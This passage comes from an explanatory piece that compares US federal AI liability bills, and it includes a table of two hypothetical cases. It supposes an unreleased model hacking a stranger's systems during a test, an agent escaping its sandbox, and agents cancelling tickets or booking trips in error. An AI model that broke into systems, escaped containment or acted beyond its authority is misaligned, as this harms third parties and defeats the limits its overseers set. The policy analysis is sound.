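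*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that immunity encourages companies to be open about their practices, because claimants can no longer use their disclosures against them. The group also warns that immunity bills could give the public little meaningful governance in return.

Under the RISE Act, if the developer in Herbosch's example published accurate error rates, the doctor could decide sensibly when to rely on the tool. But the developer would then have less reason to reduce those error rates, and a patient harmed by a bad reading would have a claim only against the doctor. If the doctor had used the tool carefully, the patient might receive no compensation.

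### Two cases under each proposal

In the first case below, an airline's licensed agent wrongly cancels a passenger's ticket, and she loses only money. In the second, a developer's unreleased model breaks into another company's systems during a test. The entries cover only what each proposal would add to existing law.

| Proposal | The airline's agent harms a passenger | A model under test hacks a stranger |
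|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer liable if careless or if the agent was defective; airline usually dismissed | Doubtful, because the bill judges defects at sale or distribution and may not let companies sue |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No change, because nobody hacked anything | Developer liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer probably liable even if careful | Developer probably liable even if careful |
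| Institute's product bill | Developer and airline could share liability, but state limits on financial losses would probably remain | Doubtful, because product law mainly covers products that someone has supplied |
| Institute's catastrophe bill | No change | Developer strictly liable, but only for a catastrophe |
| RISE Act | No change, because no professional is serving a client | No change |

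The entry for an unreleased model under the AI LEAD Act is uncertain because the bill defines design to include training and testing, so a victim could argue that a careless test was careless design. But to win that claim, she would normally have to prove that a better design was available when the developer sold or distributed the system, and an unreleased model has been neither sold nor distributed. Congress could fix this by adding the words "or tested".

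Two other federal proposals matter for deployers and users. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Unlike the AI LEAD Act, it could therefore apply to an airline that gave its agent far too much access. The AI AGENT Act would let users appoint agents to act for them on online platforms, which could settle some disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it doesn't determine when an agent's purchase legally binds the user. It therefore wouldn't help the traveller whose assistant booked a trip to the wrong Portland.

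The proposals would also reward enforced limits in different ways. Under the hacking bill, a well-built sandbox could be a complete defence, even if an agent escaped from it. Under the CLAIM Act draft, a sandbox would not be a defence, but it would reduce the number of break-ins the developer had to pay for. The difference matters most for limits that are expensive and imperfect. A developer that only has to be reasonable can stop improving its sandbox once a court would accept it, while one that pays for every break-in has a reason to keep improving it as long as each improvement saves more than it costs.
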